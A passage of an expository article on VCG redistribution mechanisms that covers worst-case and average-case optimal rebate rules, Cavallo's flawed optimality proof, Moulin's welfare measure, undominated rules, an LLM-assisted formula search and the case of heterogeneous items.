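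With four bidders and one item, only three cases matter, since there is no payment unless at least two people bid 1. Let $t_2$ be the rebate of someone who faces two bids of 1 and a zero, and $t_3$ the rebate of someone who faces three bids of 1. Someone who faces only a single 1 must get nothing. The payment is 1 in each case, and the totals returned are as follows:

- Two people bid 1: the two who bid 0 get $t_2$ each, for a total of $2t_2$.
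- Three people bid 1: each of them faces two bids of 1 and the fourth person faces three, for a total of $3t_2+t_3$.
- All four bid 1: the total is $4t_3$.

Each total has to lie between $k$ and 1. The first case requires $t_2 \ge k/2$ and the last requires $t_3 \ge k/4$. Together they make the middle total at least $7k/4$, which must not exceed 1, so $k$ can be at most $4/7$. Setting $t_2 = 2/7$ and $t_3 = 1/7$ achieves this bound. Each person then gets $\frac27$ of the second-highest bid among the others, minus $\frac17$ of the third-highest. The subtraction lets the rule return more when only two people want the item, without returning more than the auction collects when a third does.

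The general problem has the same form:

$$\text{maximise } k \;\text{ subject to }\; km \;\le\; j\,t_{j-1} + (n-j)\,t_j \;\le\; m \quad\text{for } j=m+1,\dots,n,$$

with $t_m = 0$ and no $t_j$ negative. At $j=n$ the second term disappears. This is a linear program, a maximisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The constants follow from $c_j = t_j - t_{j-1}$.

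Guo also solves it by hand. The largest share that a linear rule can guarantee is

$$k^* \;=\; 1-\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{j}},$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. For a single item this simplifies to $1-\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1}$. Only one linear rule reaches it. Its constants start out positive, alternate in sign and get smaller in size.

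With five bidders and one item, each bidder gets

$$r=\tfrac{11}{45}\,x_2-\tfrac19\,x_3+\tfrac1{15}\,x_4,$$

and the total returned is $\frac{11}{15}b_2+\frac{4}{15}(b_3-b_4+b_5)$. The bracket cannot be negative because $b_3$ is at least as large as $b_4$, so at least $\frac{11}{15}$ of the payment always goes back. The Bailey–Cavallo rule guarantees only $\frac35$.

The gap widens quickly as the group grows. For one item, the largest share of the payment that each rule can lose is:

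| Bidders | Bailey–Cavallo rule | Worst-case optimal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 16.1% |
| 7 | 28.6% | 9.52% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 5.51% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 1.76% |
| 15 | 13.3% | 0.086% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.0036% |

With three bidders the two rules are identical.

### Why no rule can guarantee more

The proof that four bidders can't be guaranteed more than $\frac47$ also applies to nonlinear rebates, such as those that depend on products of bids or jump when a bid crosses a threshold. It uses only the amounts a rule pays out in particular cases, $t_2$ and $t_3$, and these are defined for any rule. Guo extends the same chain of inequalities to every $m$ and $n$ with at least two more bidders than units. The limit stays the same if participation is no longer voluntary. The theorem covers rules that treat bidders alike, but favouring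 some bidders wouldn't raise the guarantee, because averaging such a rule over all the ways of assigning people to its roles gives a rule that treats everyone alike and guarantees at least as much.

The alternating sum used to prove that exact balance is impossible also shows where the formula comes from. With four bidders whose values are 0 or 10, any rule must waste a total of at least 30 across the profiles with an even number of tens. None of this waste can occur in the profile with no tens, where there is no payment and the rule must return exactly zero. It must therefore fall on the other seven profiles, six with two tens and one with four. In at least one of them, the rule must waste at least $30/7$, or about 4.29, of the payment of 10. The worst-case optimal rule wastes exactly $30/7$ in each of the seven.

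With $n$ bidders, the total waste is $n-1$ full payments, which can be spread over $2^{n-1}-1$ profiles. Going from nine bidders to ten raises the waste from eight payments to nine and the number of profiles from 255 to 511, so the largest loss falls from 3.14 to 1.76 per cent. As the group grows, each additional bidder comes closer to halving the loss. The same is true for any fixed number of units.

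*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026) lists worst-case optimal rules for multi-unit auctions among the known results.

### Allowing a deficit

If an outsider is willing to top up the rebates when necessary, the group can get closer to balance. Guo measures how far the rebates miss the payments in either direction, as a share of the payments, and finds the rule whose largest miss is smallest. It misses by at most

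$$\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{\sum_{j=m+1}^{n}\binom{n}{j}}.$$

With four bidders and one item this is $\frac{3}{11}$, or 27.3 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent when deficits are forbidden. A deficit in a profile with three tens adds to the alternating sum with the same sign as waste in a profile with two or four. Four profiles have three tens, so the 30 can be spread over eleven profiles instead of seven.

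The rule multiplies every rebate in the previous rule by $\frac{14}{11}$. On the bids 10, 8, 5 and 4, it returns 6.36 instead of 5. If the bids were 10, 8, 8 and 0, it would return 10.18 when the payment was only 8, and the outsider would have to pay the other 2.18.

With one item and many bidders, allowing a deficit roughly halves the largest deviation from budget balance, but that deviation is already small. With ten bidders, it falls from 1.76 to 0.89 per cent. The proportional reduction is smallest where the loss is greatest. With ten bidders and eight units, the deviation falls only from 90 to 82 per cent.

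### The flaw in Cavallo's proof

Cavallo claimed in 2006 that, among rules that treat people alike and share his rule's other properties, none "ever yields greater payoff to the agents". This is a claim about every set of bids, so a single exception refutes it. Guo compares the two rules on the bids 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, where the price is 3:

| Bid | Other bids | Bailey–Cavallo rebate | Worst-case optimal rebate |
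|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 4, 3, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **Total** | | **2.60** | **2.73** |

The exact totals are $\frac{13}{5}$ and $\frac{41}{15}$. The newer rule treats all bidders alike, never runs a deficit and never pays a negative rebate, so it meets all of Cavallo's conditions, and it returns more.

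He proves by contradiction that no bidder's rebate can exceed $1/n$ of the second-highest bid among the others. Suppose one bidder's rebate does, and take a set of bids in which every bidder faces that same second-highest bid among the others. According to the proof, every rebate would then be at least as large as hers, and the rebates would total more than the payment.

The bidder with value 2 in the table gets 0.69, which is more than the limit of 0.60 in the proof. If she bids 3 instead, the bids are 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1, and every bidder faces a second-highest bid of 3 from the others. Her rebate is still 0.69, and the top two bidders get the same. The two lowest bidders get only 0.47 each, because the third-highest bid they face has risen from 2 to 3. The rebates total exactly 3, so the rule returns the whole price without a deficit. If all five bidders got 0.69, the total would be 3.44,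 which is more than the price.

The mistake is in a lemma just before the theorem, where Cavallo claims that in the best rule the rebate must increase with the second-highest of the other bids. To prove it, Cavallo supposes that a rebate is smaller for one set of bids than for another with a lower price, and replaces the smaller rebate with the larger one. This overlooks that the other rebates have to come out of the same payment, so how much one person can safely receive depends on what the rule gives everyone else. As a result, there may be no rule that is best for every set of bids, although Cavallo assumes in the lemma that one exists.

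A narrower version of the claim holds. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) describes it as optimality among "surplus-anonymous" rules, a class it calls quite restrictive. Under these rules, a person's rebate depends only on her surplus guarantee, which for one item is the second-highest of the other bids. Two people with the same guarantee therefore receive the same rebate, as the proof requires. The class leaves out some rules that treat people alike, although Cavallo thought it included them all. With bids of 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1, for example, all five people have a guarantee of 3, but two of them receive a smaller rebate.

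The newer rule isn't always better either. If one of the two lowest bids in the table rises from 1 to 2, the worst-case optimal rule returns only 2.47, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule still returns 2.60. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the difference is larger. The bidders with values 10 and 8 get 0.86 each under the newer rule, the one with value 5 gets 1.71 and the one with value 4 gets 1.57. That makes 5, compared with 6.50 under the older rule. The layers show where the money goes:

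| Layer | Height | Payment | Bailey–Cavallo returns | Worst-case optimal returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four bidders | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.29 |
| Top three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top two | 3 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.71 |
| Top bidder only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6.50** | **5** |

Compared with the older rule, the newer rule returns 0.21 more in the layer where only two people compete and 1.71 less in the layer that all four share. If all four people bid 8, the older rule would return everything and the newer one only 4.57. A small group that expects bids to be close together therefore gives up a good deal of money to protect itself against a case that may never arise. In small groups, the older rule also returns more on average when bids are random.

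### Measuring the loss against welfare

Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, independently derived the same rule using a different measure of loss. He divides the wasted money by first-best welfare, the total value of the efficient decision, instead of by the payments. With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the worst-case optimal rule wastes 3, which is 37.5 per cent of the payment but 30 per cent of first-best welfare.

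Moulin objects that auction revenue is "not a good proxy for the potential welfare gains" because it can be far smaller than those gains. If the bids are 1,000, 8, 0 and 0, the Bailey–Cavallo rule wastes 4. That is half of the payment but only 0.4 per cent of what the item is worth to the winner, so a group would be mistaken to turn down the auction because it might lose half the payment.

The share of payments returned, which Guo calls a natural criterion, and Moulin's ratio both stay the same if all the bids are converted from dollars to euros. Guo points out this property for the share of payments, but it is no reason to prefer either measure. Moulin's ratio, which measures the loss relative to welfare, seems more useful to a group deciding whether to use an auction at all. A guarantee on the share of payments is stronger, because payments never exceed first-best welfare. If a rule always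 returns 98 per cent of the payments, the group never loses more than 2 per cent of its first-best welfare.

For a single item, the smallest possible loss is $\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}-1}$ under both measures, because the worst case for the optimal rule includes bids such as 10, 10, 0 and 0, where the payment equals first-best welfare.

### More units and voluntary participation

With two or more units, the measures can lead to different rules. If there are at least as many units as positive bids, VCG collects nothing, so a rule that guarantees a share of the payments has to return exactly nothing. Moulin's measure is less strict, because the units are still worth something to the people who get them and taking a little money from the group counts as only a limited loss. By charging people in such cases, a rule can return more in others, but some people end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

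Suppose three people share two units. Under Moulin's best rule, each receives $\frac35$ of the lower of the other two bids minus $\frac15$ of the higher. If the bids are 10, 0 and 0, the auction price is zero, but the two people who bid zero must each pay 2. The group loses this 4, which is 40 per cent of first-best welfare and the largest share it can lose under this rule. If participation has to be voluntary, the loss can reach 100 per cent.

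Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*, confirms that participation in the best rule is voluntary with one unit but not with two or more. For ten bidders, his formulas from 2007 give these worst-case losses as a share of first-best welfare:

| Units | Participation voluntary | Participation not voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 16.9% |
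| 5 | 49.2% | 28.5% |
| 7 | 78.3% | 10.0% |
| 9 | 100% | 0.35% |

In larger groups, the worst-case losses with and without voluntary participation depend mainly on $m/n$, the number of units per bidder, and the critical value is one half. If $m/n$ stays below a fixed level less than one half, both losses shrink exponentially as the group grows. At one half they shrink much more slowly and are about $1.6/\sqrt n$ with voluntary participation and $0.8/\sqrt n$ without it. A hundred people sharing fifty units could therefore lose about 16 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second.

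When the ratio of units to bidders is above one half, the loss again shrinks exponentially if voluntary participation isn't required, but if it is, the loss never approaches zero, however many bidders join. With at least three units for every four bidders, any voluntary rule can lose at least two-thirds of first-best welfare. This follows from the formula for $k^*$, in which the loss is the first term in a sum of binomial coefficients divided by the whole sum. These coefficients are largest in the middle, so the first term is tiny compared with those that follow when $m$ is well below half of $n$. When $m$ is well above half, the terms only get smaller after the first, which therefore makes up a large part of the total.

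In the extreme case, there is one fewer unit than bidders. The price is then the lowest bid, and anyone could bring it down to zero by bidding zero. Every bidder's surplus guarantee is therefore zero, so a voluntary rule can't return anything. If three units go to people with bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the three winners pay 4 each and all 12 leaves the group. Moulin's rule without voluntary participation would return 8.40 of it, and everyone would get a rebate of between 1.60 and 2.40. But if the bids were 10, 10, 0 and 0, the two people bidding zero would have to pay 2 each.

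Moulin considers voluntary participation compelling in fair division problems, and housemates who own something together would probably resent having to pay because others want it. The rule might be acceptable if membership is compulsory anyway, and it loses far less. A group that insists on voluntary participation and has almost enough units for everyone may do better by leaving one unused.

### Bidders who want several units

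The results so far assume that each person wants only one unit. Guo and Conitzer extend them to people who want several, provided that each additional unit is worth no more to a person than the one before (nonincreasing marginal values). The guaranteed share is still $k^*$, and it can't be higher because people who want only one unit are a special case.

Each bid is now a list of numbers, so there is no single ranking to use in the formula. Guo replaces the ranked bids with auction revenues. The first number is the revenue with everyone present. The second is the average revenue after removing one of the $m+1$ people with the highest values for a first unit, and the later numbers come from removing more people in the same way. In this setting revenue never rises when someone leaves, so the numbers are in descending order, as the bids were, and the earlier calculations still apply. For a single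 item, the numbers are the second-highest bid, the third-highest and so on. Each person's rebate uses numbers calculated only from the other people's bids.

With two units and four bidders, each bidder gets back a quarter of what the auction would raise without her. Suppose the first bidder would pay 10 for one unit and 6 for a second, the second bidder would pay 8 and 3, and the third and fourth want only one unit each, at 5 and 4. The first two bidders get a unit each. The first pays 5, because without her the third would have won a unit, and the second pays 6, because without her the first would have won both, so the payments total 11. The auction would raise 8 without the first bidder, 9 without the second, 10 without the third and 11 without the fourth. The rebates therefore add up to 9.50, or 86 per cent of the payments, although the guaranteed share is only a quarter.

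If an additional unit can be worth more than the one before, as with a pair of adjoining rooms, no rule can guarantee to return any share of the payments once there are two or more units. Guo and Conitzer show that in the worst case, plain VCG without rebates does as well as any rule. Suppose there are two units. One person wants both or nothing and values the pair at 10, a second person wants one unit and values it at 10, and nobody else wants anything. Only one of these two people can get what they want, and the winner pays 10.

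None of this money can be returned if participation is voluntary. If either of the two interested people had bid zero, there would have been no revenue. If anyone else had bid 10 for a single unit, the two people who want one unit each would both have won. Neither would have paid anything, because the others would have had a total value of 10 whether or not that winner took part. Since each person could have brought the revenue to zero by changing their own bid, nobody can receive a rebate, and the whole 10 leaves the group. Allowing a deficit doesn't improve the worst case here either.

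## How much is returned on average, and does any rule always win?

The worst-case optimal rule limits its largest loss by losing some money on many kinds of bids, some of which are common. With one item and $n$ bidders, the Bailey–Cavallo rule loses money only in the layer where exactly two people compete, and it loses $2/n$ of the price there. The worst-case optimal rule loses a smaller fraction of that layer, but it also loses the same fraction of the layers where exactly four people compete, exactly six, and so on. With four bidders, it loses $\frac37$ of each of two layers, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule loses half of one.

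The average loss therefore depends on how tall the layers usually are. Suppose the values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The $n$ bids then divide the range into $n+1$ gaps with the same average width, so every layer has an average height of $\frac{1}{n+1}$. With four bidders, the average loss is $\frac12\times\frac15 = 0.10$ under the Bailey–Cavallo rule and $\frac67\times\frac15 = 0.17$ under the worst-case optimal rule. Guo gives the average losses for groups of different sizes:

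| Bidders | Average payment | Loss, Bailey–Cavallo | Loss, worst-case optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.1000 | 0.1714 |
| 5 | 0.667 | 0.0667 | 0.0889 |
| 6 | 0.714 | 0.0476 | 0.0691 |
| 7 | 0.750 | 0.0357 | 0.0357 |
| 8 | 0.778 | 0.0278 | 0.0245 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.0182 | 0.0080 |
| 15 | 0.875 | 0.0083 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.905 | 0.0048 | 0.00002 |

With one unit, the Bailey–Cavallo rule loses less on average than the worst-case optimal rule when there are four, five or six bidders. The two rules tie exactly at seven, where the worst-case optimal rule loses $\frac{2}{21}$ of each of three layers, which adds up to the $\frac27$ that the Bailey–Cavallo rule loses in one. From eight bidders on, the worst-case optimal rule is better on average too. The change comes at ten bidders for two units, 13 for three and 16 for four.

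### Using what the group expects

A group with some idea of its members' likely values can do better than either rule. Guo and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal-in-Expectation Redistribution Mechanisms*, assume that the designer knows the joint distribution of the values and look for the rule that returns the most on average. The values need not be independent, and their distributions may differ between bidders.

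The rule must still never run a deficit, whatever the bids. Without that condition the problem would be trivial. With four bidders and uniform values, the average payment is 0.60, so the group could give each bidder 0.15. No bidder could influence that amount and the average waste would be zero, but the group would run short of money whenever the payment fell below 0.60. Guo and Conitzer do drop the requirement that nobody ever ends up worse off by taking part, but if the distribution treats all bidders alike, each still gains on average.

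Among linear rules, the best choice has a simple form. For one item, the designer picks an even number $k$ and puts all the waste in the layer that exactly $k$ bidders share. The waste is then

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}}\,(b_k-b_{k+1}).$$

For $k=0$, the gap runs from the highest possible value down to the top bid, and for $k=n$ it runs from the lowest bid down to the lowest possible value. The factor in front comes from the signed sum, which implies that the waste across all profiles with an even number of ones is at least $n-1$ payments in total. There are $\binom nk$ profiles with exactly $k$ ones, so if all the waste occurs in those profiles, the waste in each is $\frac{n-1}{\binom nk}$.

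The designer should choose the $k$ that makes the average of this expression smallest. That takes only the expected highest bid, the expected second-highest and so on, which she can estimate from samples. With four bidders and values between 0 and 10, there are three options:

| Layer with the waste | Waste | Waste on bids 10, 8, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | $3\,(10-b_1)$ | 0 |
| $k=2$ | $\frac12\,(b_2-b_3)$ | 1.50 |
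| $k=4$ | $3\,b_4$ | 12 |

The first option pays each person the highest of the other bids minus 7.50, so the winner gets 0.50, each loser gets 2.50, and the members get back the whole price of 8. If the top bid were 9 instead of 10, 3 would leave the group, and if everybody bid zero, they would each have to pay 7.50. This option makes sense only if somebody almost always values the item at close to the maximum. The middle option is the Bailey–Cavallo rule. The last option does badly on these bids because the members would have to pay another 4 on top of the price.

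With uniform values, all the gaps have the same average width, so the best $k$ is the one with the largest $\binom nk$. For up to six bidders that is $k=2$, so the Bailey–Cavallo rule is the best linear rule on average. With seven or more, it is better to put the waste in a layer near the middle. For seven bidders, this reduces the average loss to 0.0214, compared with 0.0357 for both older rules. For ten bidders, it reduces the loss to 0.0039.

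With six bidders, $k=2$ and $k=4$ return the same amount on average, but for a particular set of bids one may return everything while the other does not. The $k=2$ rule loses a third of the gap between the second and third bids, and the $k=4$ rule loses a third of the gap between the fourth and fifth.

Guo and Conitzer also show how much the best linear rule can waste on average under the least favourable distribution. For one item, the limit is $\frac{n-1}{2^{n-1}}$ of the range of possible values. With four bidders and values between 0 and 10, that is 3.75, the same figure the signed sum gave earlier. The average waste reaches this limit when the eight profiles of zeros and tens with an even number of tens are equally likely. Any rule without a deficit wastes at least 30 in total across those eight profiles, so no nonlinear rule could do better on that distribution.

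Voluntary participation is again a problem when there are several units. With nine units and ten people, a voluntary rule cannot return any of the payments. The best linear rule returns 99.5 per cent on average if values are uniform, but only by sometimes charging people who would have preferred to stay out. The hardest case is again when there are half as many units as people, with 88 per cent returned for five units and ten people.

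If people can want more than one unit, a linear rule needs information about who made which bid. Guo tested rules that put all the bids for individual units into a single ranked list. With two units and three bidders, the best of them wasted 0.26 on average, compared with 0.46 for the Bailey–Cavallo rule. With seven bidders, it wasted 0.092 and the Bailey–Cavallo rule only 0.067, because the Bailey–Cavallo rule calculates what the revenue would be without each person and so uses information about which bids came from the same person.

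### Rebates from a table

In small groups, linear rules don't return all the money, and a more flexible rule can return more. Guo and Conitzer's discretised rules divide the range of values into $N$ equal intervals and take each person's rebate from a table, according to the intervals that contain the other people's bids. A linear program finds the table entries that return the most on average. Within each combination of intervals, the rebates are constant and the payment is smallest at the lowest bids, so checking those bids is enough to rule out deficits.

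As the intervals get narrower, these rules approach the best that any continuous rule can do. A second linear program shows how close they are when values are independent and identically distributed. It lets the rebates go up to the average payment within each combination of intervals instead of the lowest. The resulting table could run a deficit, so nobody can use it, but no continuous rule without a deficit can return more on average. For uniform values, Guo and Conitzer found these averages:

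| Bidders | Units | Payment | Best linear rule | Discretised rule | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5000 | 0.3333 | 0.4218 | 0.4269 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6000 | 0.5000 | 0.5498 | 0.5625 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.6667 | 0.6000 | 0.6248 | 0.6452 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.7143 | 0.6667 | 0.6701 | 0.7040 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5000 | 0.3333 | 0.4169 | 0.4269 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8000 | 0.5000 | 0.6848 | 0.7103 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.0000 | 0.8000 | 0.8944 | 0.9355 |
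| 6 | 2 | 1.1429 | 1.0000 | 1.0280 | 1.0978 |

With three bidders and one item, the table returns 84 per cent of the payment and the best linear rule 67 per cent. This advantage seems to disappear at six bidders, partly because the table uses 15 much wider intervals instead of 100. Even with 15 intervals, the table has 11,628 entries for six bidders and would have 817,190 for ten. The table is hardly needed for large groups, since the best linear rule already returns 99.5 per cent with ten bidders and one item.

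### Rules that nothing improves on

A group that has no idea what bids to expect can at least avoid a rule that another rule dominates. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* defines dominance in two ways, comparing only Groves mechanisms that never run a deficit. One rule individually dominates another if every participant always does at least as well under it and somebody sometimes does better. It collectively dominates the other if the participants' total utility is always at least as high and sometimes higher. A rule is individually or collectively undominated if no other rule dominates it in that sense.

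Collective undominance is the more demanding property, because a rule that is better for each person is also better for the total. A rule can be individually undominated but collectively dominated. The paper constructs an example for five bidders, in which the rebates jump when some of the bids are equal. A person who faces bids of 4, 4, 4 and 1 gets 1 under this rule and only 0.80 under the Bailey–Cavallo rule, so the Bailey–Cavallo rule doesn't individually dominate it, and neither does any other rule. But the Bailey–Cavallo rule never returns less in total and sometimes returns more. With bids of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, it returns the whole price of 2, while the other rule returns 1.50. Whether such a rule exists when the rebates are continuous and the possible values have no gaps is an open question.

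There is a simple test for individual undominance. A rule passes if every rebate satisfies

$$r_i(\hat v_{-i}) \;=\; \min_{v_i'}\Big[\,T(v_i',\hat v_{-i})-\sum_{j\neq i} r_j\,\Big],$$

where $T$ is the total VCG payment and the other people's rebates $r_j$ are those that would result if she reported $v_i'$. (If there is no minimum, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) In other words, whatever the others bid, she must have some bid that leaves no money over, or at least brings the leftover as close to zero as one likes. If some amount were left over whatever she bid, the group could add it to her rebate without affecting her incentives or risking a deficit.

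The Bailey–Cavallo rule passes this test for one item. Any bidder can match the second-highest of the other bids, which makes the second- and third-highest bids equal and reduces the waste to zero. The worst-case optimal rule fails the test. With four bidders, it wastes $\frac37(b_2-b_3+b_4)$. In the example, the bidder with value 5 faces bids of 10, 8 and 4, and the lowest waste she can achieve is 1.71, by bidding 0 or 8.

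The Bailey–Cavallo rule is also collectively undominated. Suppose another rule treats people alike and always returns at least as much in total. The Bailey–Cavallo rule returns everything whenever the second and third bids are equal, so the two totals must then be the same. If all four people bid 5, each faces three bids of 5, so both rules must pay the same rebate to anyone facing those bids. If the bids are 10, 5, 5 and 5, the top bidder again faces three bids of 5, so her rebate is the same under both rules. The other three all face 10, 5 and 5 and receive equal rebates, which must also match because the totals do. Repeating this step for other sets of bids eventually covers every rebate, so the two rules are identical. Rules that favour some people can't dominate it either, by the same averaging argument as for the worst-case guarantee.

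The same argument works for every rule that puts all its waste in one layer. For identical units and unit demand, *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* proves that these rules are the only undominated ones, in either sense, among linear rules that treat all bidders alike. Plain VCG is one of them only if there is one fewer unit than bidders and values can be as low as zero. The worst-case optimal rule is one of them only when it coincides with the Bailey–Cavallo rule, as it does with three bidders and one item. Some nonlinear rules must also be undominated, since some return more on average than any linear rule.

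No rule returns the most for every set of bids. Such a rule would always have to return exactly as much as the Bailey–Cavallo rule, because no rule collectively dominates Bailey–Cavallo. But with bids of 10, 8, 0 and 0, the Bailey–Cavallo rule returns 4 and the worst-case optimal rule returns 4.57.

### Improving a dominated rule

A group can repair a dominated rule by working out how much money is sure to be left over no matter what one person bids, and adding that amount to her rebate. It then does the same for each of the others in turn, taking the earlier changes into account. The resulting rule is individually undominated, and nobody's rebate goes down.

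On bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the worst-case optimal rule leaves 3 over. If the person with value 5 goes first, she gets another 1.71. If the person with value 4 goes next, he gets the remaining 1.29, and the group has recovered the whole price. The amount left over can depend on the order. In Guo's example, with bids of 13, 10, 8 and 5, the same rule also leaves 3. Of the 24 possible orders, 14 leave nothing over, but the worst leaves 1.29. People who go early gain the most, with an average of 1.39 for the first and 0.14 for the last.

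To keep treating everybody alike, the group can instead give each person $1/n$ of the amount that is sure to be left over whatever she bids, and then repeat the calculation with the new rebates. If the starting rule is VCG without rebates, the first round produces Cavallo's rule. Further rounds bring any starting rule ever closer to an individually undominated one. In the example, one round raises the amount returned by the worst-case optimal rule from 5 to 5.96.

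Guo tested both procedures on the worst-case optimal rule, with 100 random sets of uniform values for each size of auction. The percentages show how much of the original waste each procedure recovered:

| Bidders | Units | One equal round | Two equal rounds | Three people in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| 5 | 1 | 31% | 45% | 51% |
| 6 | 1 | 45% | 61% | 68% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% | 46% | 56% |
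| 6 | 3 | 32% | 46% | 55% |

For four bidders and one item, two equal rounds reduce the average loss to about 0.09, slightly less than the Bailey–Cavallo rule's 0.10. For six bidders, they reduce it to about 0.027, compared with 0.048 for Bailey–Cavallo. The rounds lower no rebate, so the improved rule still guarantees the same share in the worst case. A small group can therefore have that guarantee without the original rule's poor average results, although these estimates come from only 100 draws each.

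Cavallo's rule can't be improved this way for a single item, but it can when there are two different items and each bidder wants one particular item or the pair. With five to eight bidders, changing two bidders' rebates left 54 to 64 per cent of the waste if the auctioneer knew which item or pair each bidder wanted, and 73 to 81 per cent if not.

The main drawback is the amount of calculation. Each step requires the previous rebates for every possible set of bids, so the procedures suit auctions with few participants and few possible values. Most of the gain comes in the first steps, so the group can stop early.

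### Searching for formulas with a language model

The discretised rules return more than the linear ones, but a table with thousands of entries is hard for the members to understand or check. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to get some of the same benefit from short formulas in an auction of two units to four bidders with uniform values.

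The search starts with a Python function that gives a rebate of zero. In each round, the language model DeepSeek-V3 receives some earlier functions and writes a new one, perhaps by combining two of them or changing a coefficient. A program scores the new function by the average amount it returns on 3,000 random sets of bids, and later rounds build on the better functions.

Most functions that the model writes would sometimes return more than the auction collects, so the program corrects them before scoring. It deducts the excess equally from the rebates, without making any rebate negative. This alone would undermine the incentive to bid truthfully, because a bidder's own bid affects the size of the excess. The program therefore reduces each bidder's rebate by the largest correction that any bid of hers could have caused, given the other bids. The corrected rule is strategy-proof and never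 runs a deficit, but it may return less than necessary.

In another version of the search, the score measures how closely a function imitates a neural network that the researchers had trained to set the rebates. These are the average amounts returned, out of an average payment of 0.80:

| Method | Average returned |
|---|---|
| Bailey–Cavallo rule | 0.4935 |
| Language model | 0.5838 |
| Language model imitating the network | 0.5917 |
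| Neural network alone | 0.6254 |
| Discretised rule of 2008 | 0.6848 |
| Upper limit for continuous rules | 0.7103 |

The last two rows come from Guo and Conitzer's results for the same auction, which the 2025 paper leaves out of its comparison. The table shows the Bailey–Cavallo rule's result on a random sample, and its exact average is 0.50. The best formula closes about half of the gap between the Bailey–Cavallo rule and the discretised one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formulas, because their rebates are never negative, while the discretised rule may charge people who win nothing. The neural network's result shows that at least 0.6254 is possible without such charges.

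In the version that imitates the network, the search found the Bailey–Cavallo rule in round 65. Later functions used less familiar terms, such as the harmonic mean of the other bids, with a coefficient of 0.4 in round 268 and 0.3 in round 348. These functions are short enough to read, but a member can't work out her rebate from the formula alone, because it also depends on the correction. To find the correction, she would have to calculate the excess for every bid she could have made.

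## What changes when the items differ?

Suppose the four members are sharing two rooms instead of a single item. Each wants at most one room, but the rooms are not equally good, so each member has to report a value for each of them. VCG gives room A to bidder 1 and room B to bidder 3:

| Bidder | Value of A | Value of B | VCG payment | Revenue without this bidder | Bailey–Cavallo rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
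| 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **12** | | **7** |

The bids no longer have a single order. Bidder 2 offers more than bidder 3 for room A and less for room B.

The prices are also more complicated. Bidder 3 pays 4, which is bidder 2's value for room B. If that value fell to 2, the price would fall only to 3, because the best allocation without bidder 3 would now move bidder 1 to room B and give room A to bidder 2. The price of 3 is 5 + 8 − 10, which combines three different bids. The method of splitting bids into layers and checking only zeros and ones fails here because it relied on revenue being a fixed multiple of one ranked bid, as it was with identical units.

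### Why linear rebates fail

Gujar and Narahari first tried to extend the linear rules. Such a rule ranks the bidders, multiplies each value in the other bidders' lists by a constant that depends on the bidder's rank and the item, and adds up the results. They proved that no such rule is guaranteed to return any positive share of the payments if it treats bidders alike, never runs a deficit and keeps participation voluntary. An early version of the proof is in *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*.

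The proof for two rooms needs only two examples. If only one person wants a room, nobody pays, so the constants for the top-ranked list must be zero. Suppose instead that the top-ranked person values both rooms at 1 and the second-ranked person values only one, also at 1. Each gets a room they want and again nobody pays, so the constants for the second-ranked list must be zero too. A person's rebate can therefore depend only on the lists ranked third or lower among the other people's lists.

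If bidders 3 and 4 in the table value the rooms at zero, bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B. Bidder 1 pays 4, because bidder 2 would get the better room without bidder 1. Only two bidders now have positive values, so every linear rebate is zero and the bidders get none of the 4 back. The Bailey–Cavallo rule would return 2 of it.

Gujar and Narahari point out that their proof doesn't cover rules that pool all the other bidders' values, sort them and weight them by position. Those rules also fail. Suppose a bidder faces two values of 10 and otherwise zeros. If both 10s come from one person who would take either room, there may be no revenue, so the bidder's rebate has to be zero. If they come from two people who both want room A, the pooled list is the same, so her rebate is still zero. Each of those two people faces a single 10 and can't receive a rebate either, so the group loses the entire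 price of 10. The argument doesn't use linearity, so it rules out every rebate that depends only on the pooled values.

A linear rule can work if a single number describes each bidder. Gujar and Narahari give the example of a web page with several advertising slots, where each advertiser has a fixed value per click and some slots get more clicks than others. All advertisers then rank the slots the same way, and their bids per click can again be put in a single order. With four advertisers and two slots, the second getting half as many clicks as the first, Gujar and Narahari's linear program finds a rule that returns at least 75 per cent of the payments. If both slots get the same number of clicks, the best guarantee is 25 per cent.

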